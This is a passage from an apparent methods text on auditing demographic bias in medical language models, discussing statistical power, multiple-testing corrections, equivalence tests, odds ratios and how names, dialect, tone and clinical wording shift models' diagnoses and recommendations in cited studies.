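As in the pain audit, repeated runs don't add patients, so the strength of a conclusion about patients in general depends on the number of cases. Bellibatlu and colleagues saw this in an early version of their study, where four cases gave a floor of 13.6% and two of the six decisions seemed never to change. With 16 cases, the floor was 8.7% and every decision changed at least sometimes. They don't consider 16 cases enough to settle the floor.

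The *minimum detectable difference* is the smallest real difference that a study has a good chance of finding, usually 80%. For a demographic swap with one run per label, a standard approximation is:

minimum detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × √(flip rate ÷ number of cases)

With a flip rate of 12%, a study of 100 cases can detect a difference of about 10 percentage points. Detecting a difference half that size takes four times as many cases. If the model is less stable and the flip rate is 50%, even 400 cases can detect only a difference of about 10 points. A study that finds no difference should report the smallest one it could have detected, so that readers know how large a difference it could have missed.

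Running many tests makes a false alarm more likely. When there is no real effect, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so 20 independent tests have a 64% chance of producing at least one. The 1,386 comparisons in Young and Matthews' pain audit could have produced about 69 false alarms.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so with 20 tests, each p-value must be 0.25% or lower. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%, but it also misses real effects. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method sorts the 20 p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than its position in the list times 0.25%. That result and all those before it count as findings. On average, under some assumptions about how the tests are related, no more than 5% of the findings will be false alarms.

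Neither method helps if researchers leave out comparisons they tried, so they need to decide which tests count before they see the answers.

### Showing that a difference is small

To support a claim that a model treats two groups alike, researchers need an *equivalence test*, like those in Young and Matthews' pain audit. They set a limit, which is the largest difference they would consider unimportant, and the whole range of differences compatible with the data has to lie within it.

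With a limit of 5 percentage points, there are four typical results:

| Range compatible with the data (95% interval) | Significantly different from zero? | Within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|
| −8 to +10 points | No | Unclear |
| −1 to +3 points | No | Yes |
| +1 to +3 points | Yes | Yes |
| +7 to +15 points | Yes | No |

The first two results are both "not significant", but only the second supports a claim of equal treatment. The third shows a real difference that is too small to matter by the chosen standard. (The usual equivalence test uses a 90% interval, which is slightly narrower.)

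Researchers have to set the limit for equivalence on medical and ethical grounds, because statistics can't determine it. A difference of 5 percentage points in how often doctors order a routine blood test may be harmless, but the same difference in emergency surgery could lead to deaths. Researchers who choose the limit after seeing the data can make almost any result look like equivalence.

### Tiny effects that are highly significant

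A large study can detect differences that hardly matter. In *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, Saravi, Winkler and colleagues (2026) gave 705 dental X-rays to Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each image came with the same invented patient history and either one of ten combinations of race and sex or no demographic information. The models returned 25,380 assessments, which included a rating of how invasive the treatment should be, from 1 (monitoring) to 5 (extraction or surgery).

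Claude's score for invasiveness was 0.016 higher for Black patients than for White patients, with a p-value below 0.001. That is equivalent to moving about 16 patients in 1,000 up by one step. The largest shift on any of the study's scales with named steps was 0.055 of a step, toward a worse outlook for Black patients.

The researchers corrected for their five main outcomes, but not for comparing four groups with White patients in each of three models. Those make 60 racial comparisons in all, for which a Bonferroni threshold would be about 0.0008. The main findings would probably survive this, since the effects were around four times their standard errors. They also allowed for the fact that two answers about the same X-ray are not independent:

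effective sample size = number of answers ÷ [1 + (answers per image − 1) × correlation]

Each model gave 1,410 answers per racial group, two for each image, and the correlation between the two answers was typically 0.47. The 1,410 answers therefore carried about as much information as 960 independent ones, which is still enough to detect very small shifts.

The team ran each prompt only once, so they couldn't measure the instability floor. However, they had two versions without demographics, one with the race and sex fields marked "Not stated" and one without the fields. GPT-5.4's confidence in its diagnosis changed in 45.6% of comparisons when the researchers replaced "Not stated" with a race and sex, and for 369 of the 705 images (52%) when they just deleted the fields. The other two models' confidence also changed about as often when the researchers deleted the fields as when they filled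 them in. The share of changed answers therefore doesn't show a demographic effect. The evidence for one comes from the direction of the changes, because random changes wouldn't be expected to favour one race.

The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's race. Claude recommended root canal treatment or similar care for 97.3% of the images, while Gemini recommended extraction for 89.8%. Gemini's main diagnosis was an impacted tooth in 85.1% of the images, but the experts who labelled the dataset marked one in only 36%. So in at least 49% of all the images, Gemini diagnosed an impacted tooth where the experts had marked none.

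Saravi and colleagues make a fair point that small shifts could still add up across a whole population. An average shift of 0.016 steps means that most patients get the same recommendation and a few get a different one, which might mean losing a tooth.

### How an odds ratio made a gap look larger

The choice of statistic can also exaggerate an effect, as a famous study of doctors showed. In *The Effect of Race and Sex on Physicians' Recommendations for Cardiac Catheterization* (Schulman, Berlin and colleagues, 1999), 720 US physicians watched videos of actors playing patients with chest pain. The actors had the same scripts and gowns. Each physician saw one patient and decided whether to refer them for cardiac catheterization, in which a doctor threads a thin tube into the heart to examine it.

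The physicians referred 90.6% of White patients and 84.7% of Black patients, so Black patients were about 7% less likely to get a referral (84.7/90.6 = 0.93). Newspapers reported that they were "40% less likely" because the team had summarised the result as an odds ratio of 0.6, which the newspapers treated as a ratio of probabilities. The odds of referral are the percentage of patients referred divided by the percentage not referred. They were about 9.6 for White patients (90.6/9.4) and 5.5 for Black patients (84.7/15.3), which gives a ratio of 0.57, or 0.6 after rounding.

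The risk ratio and the odds ratio are close when an outcome is rare. Cummings explains in *The Relative Merits of Risk Ratios and Odds Ratios* that the odds ratio is further from 1 when the outcome is common. Three Dartmouth physicians, Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch, made this criticism in the same journal five months after the study, according to Dartmouth Medical School's *Dartmouth Researchers Urge Caution in Communicating Results to Public* (1999). The journal's editors then acknowledged that they should not have allowed odds ratios in the abstract. Schulman's team also agreed that the ratios had been confusing, according to California Healthline's *Racism Link in Cardiac Care Overstated*.

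The racial averages were also misleading because only Black women were referred less often. Dartmouth Medicine's *Race in cardiac care* gives the referral rate as 90.6% for White men, White women and Black men, and 78.8% for Black women. This gap of nearly 12 percentage points is twice the gap between the racial averages.

Black women were 13% less likely than the other patients to get a referral, but more than twice as likely to go without one (21.2% against 9.4%). The same gap can sound small or large, so readers need each group's rate to judge it. They also need to know whether a referral was the right decision. The Dartmouth critics thought a referral rate of almost 90% was implausibly high for these patients, given the risks of the procedure, so the lower rate did not necessarily mean worse care.

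The result for Black men doesn't prove equal treatment either. Their odds ratio was 1.0, but the 95% interval ran from 0.5 to 2.1. If 90.6% of White men get a referral, that interval is compatible with a rate for Black men of about 83% to 95%. Schulman and colleagues designed the study to detect a difference of 15 percentage points.

Woloshin also noticed that most of the gap for Black women came from the actress who played the older Black woman. The study had 720 physicians but only eight actors, one for each combination of race, sex and age. This actress's voice or manner could have affected the physicians' decisions. With only two Black actresses, adding more physicians could not have separated that effect from the effect of her race and sex.

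## Does it matter how the patient's identity is signalled?

Most demographic swaps state the patient's identity in a label, but real messages and notes rarely do. They contain other *demographic cues*, such as a name, a dialect, a writing style, a doctor's choice of words or details of the patient's care. Each of these conveys more than the patient's group, as did the actors in the study by Schulman and colleagues.

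If later training has made models careful with stated demographic labels, as Young and Matthews suggested, a model could pass a test that uses those labels and still treat patients differently because of how they write.

### Different cues for the same group

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested whether one cue can stand in for another. They started with 501 prompts in which a user asks for advice about symptoms, a salary or the law, chosen so that the right answer did not depend on race or gender. One user reports two days of unexplained weight loss and asks whether to see a doctor. By varying the wording and adding cues, the researchers produced 14.8 million prompts for GPT-5.2 and two small open models. They signalled that the user was Black or White in four ways:

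- a first name;
- African American Vernacular English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak ("I done had unexplained weight loss"), compared with standard English;
- an earlier conversation between a chatbot and a real person from the group;
- a stated label, such as "User is a Black male".

For each model and topic, the team divided the average answer for Black users by the average for White users. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, two cues for race disagreed about which group did better, with 95% intervals that did not overlap. The count was the same for gender. A researcher who used only one cue would have reached a different conclusion from the majority of cues in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. These percentages measure disagreement rather than error, because the majority may also be wrong.

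Many of the reversals may be small. Names and past conversations usually gave ratios close to 1, and a ratio could be based on up to a million prompts, so even a tiny difference can count as a reversal. OLMo2 7B, the model with the largest dialect effects, had ratios of 1.04, 1.08 and 0.92 for the three topics.

One reason for the disagreement is that models often don't connect a cue with a demographic group. When asked to guess the user's race, GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99.3% of the time from a label, 9.7% from dialect and less than 2% from a past conversation. From names, the figure was between 8.6% and 35.6%, depending on the list. A test that finds no difference between names, as the pain audit did, may therefore show only that the model rarely inferred the patient's race. But a model's guesses may not reflect everything it has inferred.

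A cue can also change a model's answer without the model guessing the user's race. OLMo2 never guessed from dialect that a user was Black, yet dialect affected its answers more than it affected the other models' answers. Tonneau and colleagues found that the reading level of the prompt predicted the answers in all nine combinations. In Llama-3.1 8B's health advice, each extra school grade of difficulty lowered the probability of "yes, see a doctor" by 1.2 percentage points.

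*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek et al., 2026) compared six cues to a user's identity in seven models, using 1,666 questions about health, law, money, politics and personal conflicts. It looked for differences by age, gender and race across 24 combinations of task and attribute. When users stated the attribute in their own message, the answers differed significantly between groups in 20 of the 24 combinations. Past conversations written by real people produced significant differences in nine, and names in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) did so in only one.

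Explicit cues thus had the strongest effects, which is the opposite of what we would expect if training had taught models to ignore them. Weeber and colleagues suggest that a model may take a user's mention of their own identity as a request to use it. A human adviser might do the same, because people don't usually say "I am Hispanic" before a question unless they think it matters. Tests with such statements could therefore exaggerate the differences that occur in ordinary use. They could also miss some, because real conversations produced differences in nine combinations, and at least one other cue produced the same differences in only two of them.

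### Typing errors, capital letters and tone

In medicine, researchers have studied writing style mainly by editing patients' messages. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, used 61 cases of cancer patients with questions for their doctors and 147 health questions from Reddit, leaving out conditions tied to one sex. They made nine edits to each, such as swapping the patient's gender, adding typing errors or making the tone more uncertain. They then asked four models, including GPT-4, whether the patient should manage at home, visit a clinician, or receive a test or other medical resource.

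The team ran every version three times and subtracted the instability floor. These are some of the results for the question about managing at home, in percentage points above the floor:

| Edit | Answer changed | Answer changed to "manage at home" |
|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 |
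| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 |

MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reports a 7 to 9% increase in suggestions to manage at home, but that figure counts changes in both directions. The increase in changes towards home care was smaller.

In the table, swapping the gender changed 7.8% more answers than a rerun did, and adding extra spaces changed 6.4% more, each with a margin of error of about 3 points. Most of the gender swap's effect could therefore come from changing the text at all, rather than from changing the gender. Gourabathina and colleagues similarly describe their results as evidence that the models are brittle, not that any one edit has a consistent effect.

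The researchers found that the edits harmed women more. After they added extra spaces, for example, the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men. But the women and men in the data were different patients with different complaints, so this is weaker evidence than a demographic swap would provide. Gaps also appeared when the researchers removed all gender markers and grouped the patients by the gender the model guessed. Those guesses may depend on the complaint, which could also affect how hard the case is.

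### Do doctors react to the same edits?

An edit may change the medical meaning of a message. A patient who says their pain is "really" bad may be in more pain, and a good doctor might respond to that. Researchers therefore need to know whether clinicians change their answers too.

In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) put the same three questions to 36 medical students and four models. The dataset contains 800 texts made from 200 cases, and three students read each text. They conclude that changes in gender and style affected the models more than the students. They base this on mutual information, which measures how well the answer to the original case predicts the answer to the edited one.

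Mutual information is a poor measure of stability here, because it also depends on how varied the answers are. Suppose a model recommends home care for 2% of patients and never changes an answer after an edit. The mutual information between its answers before and after the edit is only 0.14 bits. A student who recommends home care for half of the patients and changes 10% of the answers, equally often in each direction, scores 0.53 bits despite being less stable. The models in the study almost never recommended home care and almost always recommended tests or referrals, so their low scores don't show that they were unstable.

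Format affected the students more than the models. When GPT-4 turned a case into a conversation between a doctor and a patient and then summarised the patient's answers, the students recommended home care over 30% more often, while the models' average recommendations hardly changed. The summaries may have left out medical facts, in which case the students had good reason to change their answers.

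*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark, measured accuracy directly and used qualified doctors. It includes 6,232 versions of 1,954 cases, with edits to the patient's gender or tone. Ten physicians provided 7,356 annotations, and five models gave about 226,000 responses. The majority view of three physicians on the unedited case counted as the right answer. On unedited cases, GPT-4o agreed with that answer 91.7% of the time, and individual physicians agreed with it 90.5% of the time.

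Colourful language lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.1 points. Part of that drop may come from the choice of cases, since the team edited the tone in only two of its four collections. A better comparison uses the same cases before and after the edit, and only those where the physicians' majority view stayed the same. These are the average changes in accuracy across all the edits:

| | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
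|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 |
| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.5 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 |

The physicians look stable in this table partly because the researchers selected cases on which the physicians had not changed their minds. The table therefore doesn't compare doctors and models fairly, but it does show that the models changed correct answers when most physicians saw no reason to. On the full set of cases, gender edits lowered the physicians' accuracy by at most 2.4 points on any question, while the average drop for the models ranged from 2.2 points for Llama to 15.0 for DeepSeek.

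The edits led models to recommend less care in the 2025 triage study, but often led them to recommend more unnecessary care in the 2026 triage benchmark. Together, these results are good evidence that tone can change a model's advice, but not that patients who write in a certain way consistently get too little care.

### The same illness in the patient's own words

Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026), in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, changed far more of the text. They had a language model retell each of 1,000 medical exam cases as a clinical summary, a patient's account shaped by worries about money and work, and one shaped by family and tradition. None of the accounts stated the patient's race or income. Twelve open models with 3 to 24 billion parameters answered 63.5% of the questions correctly from the clinical version, 54.6% from the account about money and 53.1% from the account about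 family. The patients' accounts lowered accuracy by 9.6 percentage points on average (95% interval 8.2 to 11.0), and every model did worse on both than on the clinical version.

In one case, the patient had Pick's disease, a form of dementia, and no hallucinations. Eight of 11 models diagnosed it correctly from the clinical version. In the account shaped by family and tradition, the patient denied seeing "phantoms or spirits that are not there". Eight of the 11 models chose Lewy body dementia, which often causes hallucinations, apparently because they treated the denied hallucinations as present.

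The patients' accounts differed from the clinical versions in other ways too. They were more than twice as long, about half did not give the age in figures, and most added some medically relevant detail. Singh and colleagues checked whether these differences explained the gap. The gap was nearly the same for shorter and longer accounts, and it was still 6.5 points for the 106 questions where both accounts gave the age and added at most one relevant detail. In 84 accounts about money and work, the full original case appeared word for word after the patient's story, and accuracy was still 6.8 points lower than for the clinical version. Missing facts can't explain that result, but a long story might lower accuracy whatever voice it is written in.

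The study lacks the most useful control, a neutral retelling of the same length. The researchers also generated the patients' accounts at a much higher temperature than the clinical versions. It is therefore unclear how much of the 9.6 points comes from the patient's voice. The accounts also do not represent any real community. Three physicians found no missing facts in a sample of 300 retellings, but rated the accounts about family and tradition the least realistic.

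Telling the models to ignore the patient's way of speaking reduced the gap by only 14%. Having the model rewrite the account as a clinical summary and then answer from the summary worked better. In the 11 models that could do this, the gap fell from 9.8 to 4.7 points, and accuracy on the patients' accounts rose by 3.9 points. Some of the original wrong answers were therefore not due to missing knowledge. But rewriting also introduced errors, and 34% of the rewritten accounts gave a numerical age that the patient had not stated.

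### Notes that cast doubt on the patient

Doctors' wording can also affect a model's answer. In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) wrote a neutral note for each of four often stigmatised conditions: sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis (scarring of the liver) and fibromyalgia (long-term widespread pain). They then replaced neutral phrases with up to 21 that expressed doubt, blame or contempt. For example, "still has 10/10 pain" became "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10'".

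Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose one of four treatment options for each patient. The options were scored 0, 50, 50 and 100, with higher scores for more extensive care. All nine models tended to choose less extensive care when the notes contained stigmatizing language. A single phrase lowered the average score significantly, four phrases lowered it further, and seven lowered it further still. Phrases expressing doubt lowered it most.

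The researchers also varied the patient's name, age, gender and race, producing 128 versions of each note. These attributes had much smaller effects than the stigmatizing language. The comparison is uneven, because it compares as many as 21 phrases with a single change of label, but the finding is consistent with the results of the pain audit.

The study still covers only four cases, and the highest-scoring treatment isn't always the best one. The neutral and stigmatizing notes also differ in content. The neutral sickle cell note records 8–10 pain crises a year, while the stigmatizing one records only that the patient is often in the emergency department and is "narcotic dependent". In the neutral cirrhosis note, the patient finds compression stockings too tight to wear comfortably, while in the stigmatizing one the patient refuses to wear them. Whether a patient refuses treatment is relevant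 to a decision about a liver transplant, so part of the effect may be a response to different facts.

Beach and colleagues found words of doubt more often in notes on Black patients, but the average effect may be small. If such words appeared in 0.8% of notes on White patients, the odds ratio of 1.29 would imply about 1.0% for Black patients, or roughly two extra notes per 1,000. But patients with long records are more likely to have at least one such note, and a model given the whole record will have that note in its input.

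### Removing the label leaves other clues

Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Write It Like You See It*, tested whether race can still be detected in clinical notes after explicit mentions of it are removed. They collected nurses' notes on about 28,000 patients in Boston and 30,000 in New York, and deleted words such as "Black", "African-American" and "Caucasian". They trained several programs to predict whether each patient had identified as Black or White. Given a random Black patient and a random White patient, the best program would rate the Black patient as more likely to be Black 83% of the time in Boston and 78% in New York, compared with 50% for guessing. The 42 physicians who were given redacted notes could not identify race accurately.

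Some of the clues that helped the programs identify Black patients were medical, such as the names of sickle cell disease, asthma and diabetes, which are more common in those patients. Other clues came from differences in care or attention. Words for bruising, redness and paleness were strong signs that a patient was White, although nurses should check every patient for them. Staff may miss them on darker skin, and a model can't take account of a bruise that nobody recorded. The word "husband" appeared more often in notes on White women, even when the researchers compared only married women. Adding "Loving and caring" to one note changed a program's prediction of the patient's race from Black to White.

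Even without the strongest clues, the programs predicted race well above chance. In a simulation, models that Adam and colleagues trained on the redacted notes also reproduced bias in treatment decisions. Deleting the label therefore leaves information about race in the notes. But these programs had learned to predict race from thousands of examples, so their success doesn't show that a language model makes the same inference when it gives medical advice.

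Language models can infer a person's identity from text on request, sometimes by stereotyping. In an example from *Unveiling Performance Challenges of Large Language Models in Low-Resource Healthcare* (2024), Llama-3 judged an interviewee's race from "ain't", "gonna" and the person's anger about a leak in their apartment. In another example from the paper, a model diagnosed a healthy person with schizophrenia because it treated the broken sentences of ordinary speech as a symptom. That error could harm people who speak informally, whatever race the model infers.

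### Separating identity from wording

Using many names for each group prevents one unusual name from determining the result. Tonneau and colleagues took 50 names for each combination of race and gender from each of three lists. The lists had few names in common but produced almost identical changes in the answers. Using many names can't remove the effect of a feature that most names on a list share, such as an association with poverty. To control for that effect, researchers need names from different social classes within each group.

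For dialect and tone, the best comparison is a neutral rewrite that changes as many words as the cue does but gives no hint of the patient's group. If the cue adds a sentence, the comparison should add an irrelevant sentence of the same length. Suppose a model refers 70% of patients to a specialist from the original text, 60% when the message is in dialect and 64% after a neutral rewrite. Of the 10-point drop with dialect, 6 points also appear with the neutral rewrite, which leaves 4 for the dialect. Those 4 points could still arise because the model has trouble understanding the dialect, so researchers should also check whether it can report the patient's symptoms correctly.

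If the model misunderstands symptoms described in the dialect, its error may not be a demographic shortcut, because it may not have used the patient's group at all. People who speak the dialect would get worse advice either way, but a model that misunderstands them needs to get better at reading how they write. If it understands them and still treats them differently, it has to stop using what it infers about their group.

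## How can a test vary the medical evidence as well?

A model passes a demographic swap test by giving the same answer when only the patient's demographics change, so a model that ignores the patient entirely would pass. A program that replied "see a doctor within two days" to every message would have a flip rate of zero for every group, even though it would tell people having heart attacks to wait. To detect clinical reasoning, a test also has to change the medical facts and check that the answer changes with them.

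### Answers that stay the same when they should change

Models often keep a diagnosis that the evidence no longer supports. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 5,383 pairs of cases. The first case in each pair describes one disease. The second replaces only the findings that distinguish it from a similar disease, making the similar disease the correct diagnosis. The name refers to the Einstellung effect, psychologists' term for sticking with a familiar solution after the problem has changed.

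GPT-5 diagnosed 54.3% of the original cases correctly. For 51.9% of those cases, it gave the same diagnosis for the edited version, where that diagnosis was wrong. It switched to the correct diagnosis in about 29% and to a different wrong one in the remaining 19%. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept the old diagnosis in 60.9% of the cases it had first diagnosed correctly, and the rate ranged from 36.7% to 66.1% across all 17 systems.

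These cases are artificial and unusually hard. The team chose patients whose two leading diagnoses were almost equally probable in the source data, so the "correct" answer to the original case is sometimes debatable. The answers to the edited cases are more reliable, because the new findings came from descriptions of the rival disease, and four doctors approved 96.1% of a sample of 1,500 pairs. *MedEinst* doesn't test demographics, but it shows that stability can be a fault, since a model that overlooks decisive findings may look consistent in a demographic swap.

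*MEDEQUALQA* (Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) varied both the medical evidence and the pronouns. Doctors marked the decisive findings in 2,000 medical questions, and the researchers made extra versions that each left out one of those findings. They then wrote every version with different pronouns ("he", "she" or "they"), for a total of about 69,000 texts. GPT-4.1's explanations were similar across pronouns, with average similarity scores of 0.84 to 0.86, where 1 means identical meaning.

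The paper compares the explanations only between pronouns. It doesn't report how often GPT-4.1 changed its answer when a decisive finding was missing, so a model that ignored the findings could have scored just as well. It also has no instability floor, so it doesn't show how much the explanations would have differed with identical pronouns.

### Two groups and three strengths of evidence

A *crossed design* tests every combination of two factors, here the patient's group and the strength of the medical evidence. A simple design with two groups and three strengths of evidence has six versions of each case.

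The earlier example of a disease that affects 2% of one group and 1% of another can show what to expect. One version of the case has no useful findings, one has moderate evidence (a likelihood ratio of 50), and one has nearly conclusive evidence (a likelihood ratio of 5,000). The table gives the probabilities that five imaginary models would report, with the patient from the 2% group first:

| Model | No useful findings | Moderate evidence | Conclusive evidence |
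|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons consistently | 2.0% and 1.0% | 50.5% and 33.6% | 99.0% and 98.1% |
| Ignores groups | 1.5% and 1.5% | 43.2% and 43.2% | 98.7% and 98.7% |
| Relies on a shortcut | 46% and 6% | 67% and 27% | 94% and 54% |
| Has learned a false base rate | 10.0% and 1.0% | 84.7% and 33.6% | 99.8% and 98.1% |
| Ignores the patient | 50% and 50% | 50% and 50% | 50% and 50% |

The model that ignores groups uses the average base rate for everyone, assuming the groups are the same size. The shortcut model bases half its estimate on the findings and half on the group label, which it treats as a 90% probability for one group and 10% for the other. Those percentages are arbitrary, and a real shortcut could be weaker. The fourth model follows Bayes' rule but has learned a base rate of 10% for the first group.

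With moderate evidence, the five models show gaps between the two patients of 17, 0, 40, 51 and 0 points. The right gap is 17 points, but a researcher needs the true base rates to know this, and they are often missing or disputed. An ordinary swap would give the best mark to the two models with no gap, although one lacks difference awareness and the other is useless.

Judging a model on the conclusive cases doesn't require exact base rates. Even if the disease affected 10% of one group and 1% of the other, findings this strong should leave a gap of less than 2 points between the groups. The shortcut model's 40-point gap is therefore an error under any plausible base rates. The model that ignores the patient also fails here, because it still gives a 50% probability of disease to patients who almost certainly have it.

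The model with the false base rate passes the conclusive cases because strong evidence outweighs its error. These cases can therefore show that a label has displaced the findings, but not that the model has the wrong base rate. To find that error, researchers have to compare the model's answers to the weaker cases with real disease rates. The error is easiest to see in odds, because the model's odds for the first patient are 11 times its odds for the second at every strength of evidence, when the correct ratio is about 2.

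Such a test needs findings that are equally strong evidence in both groups. A biopsy or genetic test would usually be a better choice than a rash that doctors often miss on darker skin. The test also needs more cases than one that only swaps the patient's group. If each strength of evidence uses different cases, detecting a change in the gap between groups from one strength to another takes about twice as many cases per strength as detecting a gap of the same size at a single strength.

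Vohra (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested the extreme version of the first column, with no medical evidence at all. Vohra asked Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro about a medical image and described the patient's demographics, but didn't include the image. The models often named a disease anyway, and the disease varied with the description. When a 65-year-old White man asked about a mole, Claude nearly always answered melanoma. For a 32-year-old Black woman's chest X-ray, it answered sarcoidosis, "suspected, based on demographics and classic pattern". In some answers, the models acknowledged in the text that the image was missing but still listed a disease in the diagnosis field, which hospital software would be most likely to read.

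The model should have pointed out that there was no image, so these answers are errors even if the demographic links are partly true. But we can't tell from Vohra's result whether the label would still affect the diagnosis if the model had a clear X-ray.

### Clear and ambiguous cases of an eating disorder

McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, came close to a crossed design, with two strengths of evidence instead of three. They wrote clear cases of anorexia nervosa, which described severe weight loss, calorie counting and a fear of gaining weight, and ambiguous cases that also allowed other diagnoses. Each case began with a sentence or two giving the patient's gender, race, age group, income, English proficiency and type of area. They used every combination of these attributes and three writing styles, which produced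 576 clear and 576 ambiguous cases. Ten models from five companies gave a single diagnosis for each case.

In the clear cases, almost every answer was anorexia, whoever the patient was. The ambiguous cases produced large differences:

| Patients in the ambiguous cases | Diagnosed with anorexia | Diagnosed with depression |
|---|---|---|
| White | 25.4% | 24.8% |
| Black | 15.6% | 62% |
| Latino or Latina | 7.4% | 71% |
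| Asian | 46.4% | about 15% |
| Men | 29.8% | 49.1% |
| Women | 17.5% | 37.4% |
| High income | 27.2% | 40.4% |
| Low income | 20.1% | 46.1% |

The paper doesn't give the depression rate for Asian patients, but the other averages imply it. Its summary describes Black patients as "over 6 times more likely" than White patients to get a depression diagnosis, and Latino and Latina patients as over 9 times more likely. Those figures are odds ratios, and the diagnosis was actually about 2.5 times as frequent for Black patients and 2.9 times as frequent for Latino and Latina patients as for White patients.

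The demographic effects appeared almost entirely in the ambiguous cases, as they would if the models were weighing the evidence correctly. Reassuringly, no label made the models miss a textbook case of anorexia. But the one-word answers could have hidden an effect in the clear cases. The models ran at a temperature of 0.1, which raises the odds between two possible answers to the tenth power. Suppose a label lowered a model's probability of anorexia from 99% to 80%. An 80% probability is odds of 4 to 1, which would become about a million to 1 at that temperature, so the model would still answer "anorexia" virtually every time.

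The same setting can magnify a small difference in an ambiguous case. If a model gave depression a probability of 52% for one patient and 48% for another, it would answer "depression" about 69% of the time for the first and 31% for the second. This calculation is rough, because a real diagnosis takes several tokens and has more than two alternatives. Still, a small gap in the model's probabilities can produce a gap of nearly 40 points in its answers. A clinic that used a model in this way would still get the large gap. McCalla and colleagues accept that requiring one diagnosis may have amplified the differences.

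It is also unclear which patients got the wrong diagnosis. The paper describes the ambiguous cases as mainly consistent with anorexia, but its printed example is a patient who has lost weight and appetite after a stressful event, has withdrawn from other people, shows little emotion and denies being preoccupied with food or weight. Depression seems a reasonable diagnosis for this patient, and if it was the right one, the models misdiagnosed White and Asian patients most often.

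The results are even stranger when split by both race and gender. None of the ten models diagnosed depression in a White woman in 720 answers, so the rate for White men must have been about 50%. The study's statistical model puts Black men below White men, so the higher rate for Black patients came entirely from women. Latino men got an anorexia diagnosis in 7 of 720 answers and Latina women in 99, while in the other racial groups men got it more often than women.

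McCalla and colleagues suggest that stereotypes about race and gender compound each other. That may be true, but one of the ten models diagnosed depression in 62.2% of all the ambiguous cases and, surprisingly, never for a White woman. The researchers kept the clinical text identical within each matched pair but calculated the odds ratios from all the ambiguous cases together, so any differences in wording between pairs could explain part of the pattern. The vignettes are public, so other researchers can check this. The models were fairly old, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Sonnet 4.

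### Can a model say what would change its answer?

Researchers changed the evidence themselves in the studies above, but in *Beyond Accuracy*, Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) had the models change it. They gave six models 150 questions from the US medical licensing exam. After a model answered a question, the researchers picked another option as the target and told the model to make the smallest realistic change to the case that would make the target correct. The model then answered the edited question. *Counterfactual validity* is the share of attempts in which the model chose the target and the change was small and plausible.

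In one valid attempt, the question was what first dose of heparin, a drug against blood clots, to give a man who weighed 50 kg. The answer was 1,500 units and the target was 3,000. MedGemma 27B, Google's open medical model, changed the man's weight to 100 kg, which doubles the dose.

One question described a 24-year-old man with patches of inflammation in his bowel and asked which biopsy finding would be most specific to his disease. In an invalid attempt to make a different finding correct, GPT-4o mini changed the man to a woman. Its answer stayed the same, as it should have. One example is little evidence of how often models treat sex as the decisive fact, but it shows the kind of error that this test can reveal and an accuracy score can't.

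Only 228 of the 900 attempts (25.3%) were valid, and MedGemma made 95 of them. Every model was much better at answering the questions than at editing them:

| Model | Accuracy | Counterfactual validity | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | 87.1% | 63.3% | 24 points |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 82.9% | 25.3% | 58 points |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 81.6% | 10.0% | 72 points |
| GPT-4o mini | 79.4% | 24.7% | 55 points |
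| GLM-4.7 Flash | 71.9% | 10.7% | 61 points |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 55.0% | 18.0% | 37 points |

In 385 of the 672 failures, the change was too weak or irrelevant to alter the model's answer. In another 175, the model changed too much of the case, and in 104 it stated the target answer without changing the facts. The remaining eight were in an unreadable format.

The models probably understand more than these gaps suggest. The target was the first option that differed from the model's answer, and for some questions no small change could make that option correct. Writing a new exam question is also harder than answering one. On the other hand, a valid attempt may be medically wrong, because the only check on the new answer was that the model agreed with itself. Another language model, usually GPT-4o mini, judged whether each change was plausible, but no attempt failed because of its judgements,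 so it was either very lenient or unnecessary. No clinician reviewed its judgements.

The team also ran a demographic test on the same questions. They put a phrase such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with" in front of each question, using six combinations of race and sex, and compared each answer with the answer to the original question. The answer changed in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons (20.3%).

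That figure is weak evidence of a demographic effect, because the phrases often made the question nonsensical. One version introduces a 45-year-old White man and then, in the same sentence, describes a 25-year-old woman's visit to the doctor. Another adds a 45-year-old patient to a question about a medical study's statistics, which involves no patient. The study had no neutral phrase for comparison, such as "A patient presents with". The models also ran at a temperature of 0.7, so some answers would have changed anyway. The researchers had run each original question ten times and could have calculated an instability floor, but did not report one.

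The published numbers are also not fully consistent. The individual models changed their answers at rates from 16.0% for MedGemma to 59.3% for OpenBioLLM, with an average of 36.0%. Each model contributed the same number of comparisons, so the average should be 20.3%.

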